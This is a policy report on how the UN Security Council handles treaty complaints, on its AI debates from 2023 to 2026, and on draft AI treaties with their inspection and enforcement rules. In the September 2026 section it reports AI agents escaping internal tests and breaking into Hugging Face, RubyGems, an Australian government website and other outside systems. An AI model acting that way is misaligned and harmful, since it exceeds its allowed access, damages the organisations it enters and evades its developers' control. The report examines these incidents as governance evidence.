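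No government brought the worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the treaty took effect in 1975, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised his evidence with Soviet leaders in private, because they were trying to end the Cold War peacefully and a complaint to the Council would have met a Soviet veto. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

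From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an agency to the treaty. One draft would have let a conference of members suspend an offender's rights and recommend joint measures against it, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

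### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

Article VI went unused for 47 years, until Russia invoked it in October 2022. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces the complaint to a low-level campaign that Russia had run for a decade about American-funded laboratories. The campaign escalated after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March Russia said its troops had found proof of military biological work, and by the middle of May it had raised the subject at three formal Council meetings.

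In June Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V, only the second since the convention began. Cuba had obtained the other in 1997 after accusing the United States of spreading insects over its crops, and it ended without agreement. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes the evidence that Russia presented in Geneva in September 2022:

- **A patent:** An American inventor had patented a drone that could release infected mosquitoes.
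- **Collections of germs:** Ukrainian laboratories kept samples that Russia said had little to do with the country's common diseases.
- **A drone:** Russia said that a Turkish-made aircraft could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.
- **American money:** The Pentagon had paid for work at Ukrainian laboratories under a programme for reducing threats from dangerous materials.

Most of these facts had an ordinary explanation. A patent describes an idea and does not show that anyone built the device, and public health laboratories keep dangerous germs in order to recognise them. The Pentagon's work was done under a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry to prevent the spread of pathogens and know-how that could be used in weapons, both of which Ukraine had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia also cited research on migratory birds and bats as possible carriers, but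 scientists in many countries study how wild animals spread disease. Norway's government examined the documents closely and concluded that they strongly suggested a peaceful purpose.

Lentzos counts 89 member states at the meeting, plus Syria, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. Forty-two rejected the allegations against Ukraine and the United States. Eight thought Russia had raised questions worth answering, but none of them accused either country of breaking the convention. Another 25 took no public position. The meeting could not reach a finding because it worked by consensus and included both Russia and the countries it accused.

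#### The vote of 2 November

On 24 October Russia sent the Council its complaint, about 310 pages long, which repeated the evidence that had failed to persuade states in Geneva. Three days later Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told members that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, according to the UN account of the meeting. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, mocked the assurance. He had a point, because the UN's disarmament office relies on government declarations that it cannot check. The detailed examination in Geneva was stronger evidence against Russia's claims.

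Russia attached a draft resolution to the complaint, proposing that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate Ukraine and the United States and report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The draft did not name a chair, describe any method or specify how investigators would enter Ukraine, part of which Russia was occupying. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) says that some members asked for a precise mandate because the commission would set a precedent, and that Russia put the draft to a vote unchanged.

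On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for Russia's draft resolution to investigate its complaint. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records the members' different reasons. Ireland and Albania thought the evidence was worthless. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. The United Arab Emirates wanted members to agree first on how Article VI should work, and Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own accusation. China said Ukraine and the United States had not answered all of Russia's questions.

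Three permanent members voted against the draft, but their votes did not count as vetoes. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) infers from the president's wording that the Council had treated the matter as procedural. Security Council Report gives a simpler and more convincing explanation. A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, and this one was seven votes short. If Russia had won nine votes, the Council would have faced the question of whether a permanent member can veto the creation of a body to gather evidence, which had divided it over Czechoslovakia in 1948 and Laos in 1959.

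The elected members stopped Russia's bad-faith complaint without a veto. They could do so because Russia had already shown its evidence to dozens of governments that knew the subject. An accusation about a secret AI project would reach the Council without that earlier scrutiny. Russia also faced few consequences for misusing the procedure. It gained a platform at several Council meetings, forced Ukraine and the United States to spend months answering the complaint, and kept the right to complain again.

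An honest accuser would have struggled to meet the same standard. Pasechnik's 1989 account was true, but without inspectors a sceptical Council could have treated it as one defector's story. When nobody can visit and check, governments judge a claim by how much they trust the accuser, so they might one day reject a true accusation from a state with a poor reputation.

Russia tried to change the rules weeks later, at the convention's review conference. Its paper *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022) maintains that only the Council may investigate a breach, including the use of biological weapons. That reading would exclude the Secretary-General's Mechanism and let any permanent member of the Council veto an investigation. The conference instead set up a working group to look at compliance and verification, among other subjects. In that group, Kazakhstan (2024) proposed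 an agency that would help with investigations, but only after the Council had decided to hold one. In November 2026 the convention had 189 members and still no independent body to inspect them, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026).

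## AI before the Security Council, 2023–2026

The Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. Nobody had accused a state of wrongdoing, and no treaty gave members a standard for judging a state's AI development. The Council has held at least one formal meeting on AI every year since, under its broad standing agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". A government with a complaint about an AI project could also try to use that item. By early December 2026 the Council had adopted no resolution and agreed on no statement about how states or companies may develop AI.

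| Date | Convened by | Outside speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Yann LeCun (Meta) | AI in general |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) | AI and international peace and security |
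| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Safety risks of advanced AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Technology sector representatives | Technology and conflict resolution |

### Three meetings, 2023–2025

The British Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the 2023 meeting and told members that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the IAEA as one possible model, China Daily (2023) reported. China's ambassador proposed five principles for governing AI and said the technology must not become a "runaway horse". The United States warned governments not to use AI to censor or repress people. Russia's deputy ambassador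 doubted that the Council should be discussing AI.

The United States convened the next meeting, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the meeting to make the remark in its title and to oppose "discriminatory barriers". The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so he was fairly clearly referring to those restrictions. China might see a proposal to track or withhold chips from a suspected AI project as another such barrier.

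Members also met informally in Arria-formula meetings, which individual members host and which produce no decisions. According to Security Council Report, Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation, and Greece, France and South Korea hosted another in April 2025.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the September 2025 debate. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres asked for human control over the use of force, coherent rules for AI, protection against fabricated information, and help for countries that lack computing power and training. Choi argued for smaller systems that more countries could afford to build. Lee feared that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain".

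Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, described three dangers: the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use, and the loss of human control. He said that countries that do not trust each other need agreements they can check, so he asked for research on software and hardware verification technology comparable to what governments had developed for nuclear weapons. This request bears more directly on reporting than any other made at the three meetings, because without such technology a government could accuse another of a secret AI project but not show the Council that the accusation was true.

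The states' positions were already far apart. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, told members that superintelligence was on the horizon, in a speech titled *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the UN would not dictate American AI policy (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*). Five months later, at a summit in New Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

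The closest the Council came to a result was a joint statement that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025 with the support of Denmark, France and Greece. The other eleven Council members did not join it. The four countries promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

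### The companies' warning, 23 September 2026

France called its meeting after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, cited in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). A European diplomat told Reuters that the meeting was meant to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, which fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

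The best-documented incident was the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped an internal test. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face's investigation traced some 17,600 steps the agents took in five days. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also played a part in a May incident at RubyGems, a public software repository. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during similar tests.

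Delangue's testimony about the July breach was the closest the Council has come to hearing a report about dangerous AI. He described what had happened to his company. OpenAI had already acknowledged the breach, and its chief executive also spoke. But both companies are American, and no government had accused another. Members took the testimony as an example of a general problem, and nobody asked them to investigate.

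Another incident did affect a foreign government. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and opened public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express. The site held statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Australia had no seat on the Council but could have complained to it under Article 35 of the Charter. That would have meant bringing an ally's company before a body where the ally has a veto, and Australia had less confrontational ways to raise the matter.

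#### What the speakers asked for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of the proposals:

- **Bengio** asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Altman** asked for common standards for measuring what advanced systems can do and how risky they are. He also wanted accurate and rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other.
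- **Amodei** proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments, common tests for models, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
- **Delangue** suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

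Bengio told members that the agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". Without a common definition, governments can treat the same event as a crime, a product fault or a threat to security, and each label would send it to a different authority. Delangue's traces, which record an AI agent's actions, would help with proof. They might be the nearest equivalent to the particles a nuclear inspector can find on a wall, provided that nobody deletes them.

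All four speakers wanted some form of incident reporting, which depends on somebody noticing an accident and being willing to disclose it. People running a secret project would have strong reasons to hide any accident, and the project could be dangerous long before anything went visibly wrong. Amodei's verification proposal would come closer to detecting a secret project, but only after states had made commitments that could be verified.

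The companies also had an interest in what they recommended. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the industry's warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He rejected the companies' excuse that competition leaves them no choice, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for governments to license the most advanced AI. Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, depends on openly shared models, warned against science-fiction imagery and argued for more open-source AI. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

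#### How the permanent members answered

France went furthest. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must be able to see and assess what AI companies are doing. He also promised to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

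The United States opposed global regulation of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international bodies should share good practice instead of building a global regulatory scheme. Russia's deputy ambassador similarly said that each state should set its own controls to keep AI under human command, and that international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

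Speaking for China, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked states to give development and security equal weight. He was friendlier to the UN than Kratsios was, but published accounts of his speech contain no proposal for inspections or for limits on anyone's AI projects.

The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, RMF24 reported. The Council can struggle to agree on much smaller steps. Twelve days earlier, it had been due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, which needs the consent of all fifteen members. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the negotiations were reportedly tense, partly because of new wording on technology.

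The United States objected to regulating AI but was willing to discuss it. It convened a meeting on AI in 2024 and sent a senior official to both September meetings. A government that described a suspected project to the Council would therefore be joining a discussion in which every permanent member already takes part, but it would find much less support for doing anything about the project.

### November 2026

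Latvia made technology the theme of its first presidency of the Council. Its ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak, *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). Latvia and Greece also set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November.

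President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the debate six days later. Its scope ran from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery after wars, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). AI development was a minor theme. Guterres warned of the military use of AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commerce and geopolitical rivalry, Yeni Şafak reported. India's ambassador was most worried about terrorists and other private groups misusing AI, and about manipulated data distorting governments' decisions, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

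Governments have been slow to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons, though they have discussed the danger for years. In September 2025 Guterres asked the Council for a treaty on them within a year. The week before the November debate, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Global Issues.

### Five gaps

New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the September 2026 meeting, argues that the Council knows about AI but has no machinery for dealing with it. The Center identifies five gaps:

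1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. Its work on particular countries does not consistently take AI into account.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
4. Its members have done little to work out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39, the finding that opens the way to sanctions or force.
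5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including prevention, mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The lack of expertise would matter as soon as a report arrived. In 2003 the IAEA could tell the Council that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, because its inspectors had visited the factory and knew what a centrifuge needs. No one has a comparable role for AI. The Council hears the experts that its president invites, usually for a few minutes each, and in September 2026 three of the four outside speakers ran AI companies. If one government produced records of a dangerous training run and another called them fabricated, members would have to rely on their own agencies, and most have none able to judge.

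Kratsios made a related point when he told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He concluded that each country should build its own expertise, while the Center proposes regular AI briefings for the whole Council. The American approach would leave the countries with the strongest AI industries best able to evaluate accusations, including those against themselves.

Members have not settled how to apply Article 39 to AI. One of at least three open questions is how likely a disaster must be before it counts as a threat now. The Council's 1992 statement on weapons of mass destruction concerned devices whose effects were already known, but the worst dangers of AI are forecasts. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states should plan for a loss of control even if its "probability is small".

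Another question is whose conduct counts. The Center observes that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors, but the most capable AI comes from private companies, whose governments may not know everything the companies are doing. The Council need not find intent, since it found the 2014 Ebola outbreak to be a threat without blaming anyone. But members would have to say whether the threat was the company, the system it had built or the government that allowed it.

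The hardest question is where to draw the line between projects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty separates the five states that may have nuclear weapons from the rest, so the Council could condemn North Korea's bomb without condemning its own permanent members. No such line exists for AI. If the Council found that one company's training run threatened the peace, the same finding could also apply to rivals in other countries doing the same thing. Permanent members with large AI industries therefore have a strong reason to leave the meaning of Article 39 vague.

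Responsibility was easier than usual to establish in the Hugging Face case, because the victim kept good records and OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. A government with similar evidence about a foreign laboratory could not count on an admission.

The Center does not recommend a new Council body or agenda item, because the permanent members do not agree on creating one. It prefers to adapt what exists, and the expert group that Latvia and Greece set up two months later is a modest step of that kind. The group could narrow the first gap if it regularly brought in specialists, but an informal group can neither investigate nor make findings for the Council. The Center also focuses mainly on AI in conflicts, including targeting, cyberattacks and the evasion of sanctions. Its advice to consider AI in the Council's work on individual countries would do little about a secret project in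 the United States or China, since the Council has no standing agenda item on either country.

### The UN scientific panel

Much of the UN's work on AI has taken place outside the Council. In 2023 Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body to serve for one year. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented its preliminary report shortly before the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

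Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. At the Dialogue, Guterres called for a global system of governance and said an experiment was being run on human societies, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

The panel could supply some of the expertise the Council lacks. Its members come from many countries, so an accused government would find its assessments harder to dismiss than a rival's intelligence. But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. It also does not rule on whether a particular government has done wrong. It could advise the Council on whether an alleged project was technically plausible, but it could not establish whether the project existed.

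### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made their own arrangement the day after the September meeting, when Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). According to the White House's account of 25 September, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

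The announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Times of Israel, the two governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before the summit. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which let leaders exchange messages in a crisis but gave neither side a way to check what the other said.

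According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's new name for the technology. Researchers use the term much more narrowly, so a formal complaint that a state was "developing super intelligence" could be ambiguous. In the White House's usage, it would apply to every country with an AI industry.

The channel has clear advantages over the Council for the two governments, because either could warn the other of an accident within minutes and in private, without accusing anybody or inviting a veto. If it works, Washington and Beijing will have less reason to take their suspicions about each other to the Council. Other countries gain less, because nothing in the White House's account would require either government to inform the Council, or to warn a third country whose systems an escaped agent had entered.

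Britain is trying to involve more governments through the G20, a group of large economies that includes all five permanent members. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Under the plan, described in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the compact would need American and Chinese consent and could not by itself compel either country to open a laboratory to inspection.

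## Draft AI agreements and their link to the Council, 2023–2026

Governments have not agreed on any limit that an AI project could break, so researchers have drafted agreements. One draft from 2023 would require states to report suspected attempts to build dangerous AI to the Security Council. Later drafts have much more detailed complaint procedures but give the Council a smaller role.

### A duty to report

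In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show their governments that they were following safety and security rules. The treaty would also ban developing human-level AI or superintelligence, regardless of how little computation it took.

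The reporting duty is in the fifth paragraph of Article II. Each member state would have to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and tell the Security Council whenever it suspected "an individual or group" of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of attempting to do so.

Miotti's clause would go further than the weapons treaties by requiring every member government to report to the Council on suspicion alone. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention may complain to the Council but need not, and the IAEA must report a state only after its Board has found non-compliance. A duty like Miotti's might have made it harder in 1989 for Britain and the United States to keep Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Soviet biological weapons from the Council.

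The clause has several weaknesses. "An individual or group" fits a private developer better than a government laboratory. A government that did not want to report could claim that it had no suspicions, and there is no penalty for failing to report. The definition of dangerous AI includes any system that poses severe risks to national security, so a conscientious government might have to report many projects. The draft also leaves the response entirely to the Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

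Miotti added two quicker channels. Leaders would have a hotline for AI threats, which states would use to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected breaches. Civilian developers would have a similar channel and a duty to use it. States would also have to protect whistleblowers who reported unlawful or dangerous work to a government or a trusted international body.

But members would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency. Until that agency existed, the Council would receive reports with no inspectors to check them, as it did with Russia's complaint about Ukraine in 2022.

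### What would count as a breach

The fullest drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, published a revised version. Its decision-making is very different, but the main limits are the same:

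- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** developers may train a model without telling anyone.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** the state must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and wait for approval.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** no training.
- **Further training of a finished model:** no more than 10^23 FLOP. This also applies to models that predate the agreement.
- **Chips:** any group with more computing power than sixteen H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

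The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A developer with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could not finish a banned run in a useful time. Linking several such clusters would be faster, but both versions forbid that.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using such models, because many are already public and nobody could recall them.

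Both versions would make a complaint easier to prove, because they presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. The accuser would not have to show what the developers intended.

States would also have 120 days to register their chip clusters, including the location, type and number of chips, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. An undeclared cluster would therefore be a breach even if no one could discover what it had computed. Iran's secret construction at Natanz was harder to act on because the original rule did not require Iran to declare the plant at that stage.

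However, the presumption about motive is crude. A company that trained an ordinary chatbot slightly above the limit would be legally presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, which under these drafts can be grounds for military action.

### A complaint, step by step

Suppose one member suspects that another is hiding a large cluster. In the November version, the complaint would go through an executive council, which governs the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General:

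1. The accuser notifies the accused state and shares its concern with the Director-General and the executive council. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the executive council to help. The executive council provides any relevant information it holds, and can ask the technical body to gather documents or hold closed meetings.
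3. The accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The executive council may approve it, ask for more information or drop the matter.
4. Once the executive council calls for an inspection, the accused has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. Inspectors acceptable to both sides examine the site. They pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.
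6. The executive council rules on whether there was a violation. If there was, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which may include force.

If the executive council approved an inspection right after the clarification, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the first notice. A member with credible information can also request an inspection without first asking for clarification, which could cut the wait to little more than a day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled much of this procedure, allows up to ten days for clarification alone.

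But only the accused state faces deadlines. The executive council has none for approving an inspection or giving a ruling, the decisions most likely to cause a political dispute. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but acknowledge that no agreement could force them to.

The right to search departing vehicles would have been useful at Falluja in 1991, when Iraqi lorries drove off with enrichment equipment. It would be less useful at a data centre, where staff could send out a copy of a model over the network. Inspectors might still find the chips, since moving thousands of them in a day is hard. Members could hold at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the executive council changed the limit.

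#### Protection for insiders

To encourage insiders to come forward, both MIRI versions would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith provide credible information about a violation, as well as relatives and associates put at risk by the disclosure. States could not allow anyone to dismiss, prosecute or threaten these people, or to enforce confidentiality agreements against them. States would also have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and the agency would run a confidential channel that could accept anonymous reports. Retaliation would itself be a violation, so other members could complain about it.

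Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear treaty has no such protections, and an informant depends on whatever national law provides. They cite US precedents for the asylum clause. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Asylum is probably the most valuable of these protections, because the others depend on a government that the whistleblower may be accusing. It could also attract people with invented stories, as the prospect of a new life in Germany may have attracted Curveball. A quick inspection would test such stories well. The drafters considered letting states pay whistleblowers, but recognised that governments might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

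### Who could block an inspection

The two MIRI versions differ most in who decides.

| | Book version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive council** | 15 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may add others |
| **Approving a challenge inspection** | Majority | Consensus |
| **Finding a violation** | Majority | Consensus |
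| **Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself?** | Only with enough other votes | Yes, alone |
| **Details of declared training runs** | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Available to the United States and China |

The book version copies the Security Council's membership but removes the veto. Eight of fifteen votes would be enough to authorize the inspection of a site in any member state, including the United States or China. This resembles the IAEA Board, where the permanent members have seats but no special voting powers.

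Getting those countries to join would be difficult, because each would have to let states with little or no AI industry vote to send inspectors into its most valuable laboratories. If a country joined and later refused entry, the executive council could call for sanctions, but only the Security Council could make them binding on every state, and the accused country could veto them there.

In the November version, Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small executive council can respond faster, and that powerful states will join only if joining serves their security. So they give each of the two countries a veto over inspections, including inspections of itself.

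Under the November version, an inspection requires the agreement of every member of the executive council. This is weaker than the chemical convention's procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Copying the convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused votes would not help much, because if the United States accused China, nobody would be left to vote.

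Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards between the United States and China. Each country would run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learned. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere, would need inspectors from both countries on site and written approval from both. Either country could stop a declared run without winning a vote. But an undeclared site would have no inspectors, and the veto would protect the kind of project that a complaint is most needed to expose.

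Complaints against other countries would be easier to pursue. Russia, France and Britain would have no veto unless the two founders, the United States and China, gave them seats, so the founders could together order an inspection in any other member state. A third country that suspected the United States or China could request an inspection, but it would need the suspected country's consent.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear treaty. It recommends designing AI governance so that powerful states cannot shield themselves as they can with Security Council vetoes. The book version includes this safeguard at the inspection stage, while the November version omits it so that the two leading AI powers might sign.

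### Where the Security Council comes in

Neither MIRI version requires anyone to report a suspected project to the Security Council. In both, Article XII lists measures that states should try before protective actions, including economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an "appeal to the UN Security Council for action". These are only examples, and states may skip all of them in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Since a training run may take only a few months, a government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

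An appeal under this article would be an ordinary complaint from one government. It would not carry the authority of a referral unless the executive council had already found a violation.

The November paper comes closer to a referral only in its commentary. Under the chemical convention, the OPCW's governing bodies bring particularly grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite this rule and suggest that recommendations from the executive council they propose "may be similarly escalated". The draft agreement itself contains no such step, though the drafters could add one in a sentence.

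A clause on referring cases to the Security Council would be useful mainly for dealing with countries that stayed outside the treaty. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, but a Chapter VII resolution can bind every UN member. MIRI's drafts instead rely on export controls and, as a last resort, force against outsiders. Under the November version's consensus rule, a referral would also reach the Council with American and Chinese support, leaving only Russia, France or Britain to veto a resolution. Under the book version, a majority could refer a case without the support of any permanent member.

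MIRI's agreement also gives the Security Council no role when a member leaves. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must notify the Council, but a state leaving MIRI's agreement would give twelve months' notice to the agreement's own agency. During that time it would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, and it could still be the target of protective actions afterwards.

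Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions after a nuclear test. The sanctions did not involve force, so they do not show that one state may attack another for leaving a treaty.

### Force before any attack

Protective actions are the most contentious part of MIRI's drafts. They include cyber sabotage, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware in any country, whether or not it has joined the agreement. States would need credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence. They would have to use no more force than necessary, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had ended. They could not seek territory or a change of government. Members would promise not to retaliate, and the executive council would review each action.

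Both versions base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. They say the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions".

The UN Charter generally prohibits states from using force against each other. The legal commentary *Resorting to the use of force in nuclear operations* applies this rule to nuclear weapons and recognises two justifications, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Lawyers disagree about when self-defence can begin. Article 51 allows it if "an armed attack occurs", which strict readers take literally.

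Others accept a right to strike first if an attack is about to happen. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, by the Czech law firm ARROWS, gives the usual tests: the threat must be imminent, force must be necessary, and the response must be proportionate. A panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan took a similar view in 2004 and concluded that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect its perceived security interests beyond the article's strict limits.

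Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would allow AI systems built into machines to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call "highly provocative". Their paper concerns AI that defends a state, not attacks on another state's AI projects. But MIRI's clause depends on the same premise, that a sufficiently grave threat can justify force before it is imminent.

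The best legal argument for the clause relies on the view, held by some governments and lawyers, that a threat is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the harm is still some way off. If nobody could stop a superintelligent system once it existed, that last chance would come before its developers finished training it.

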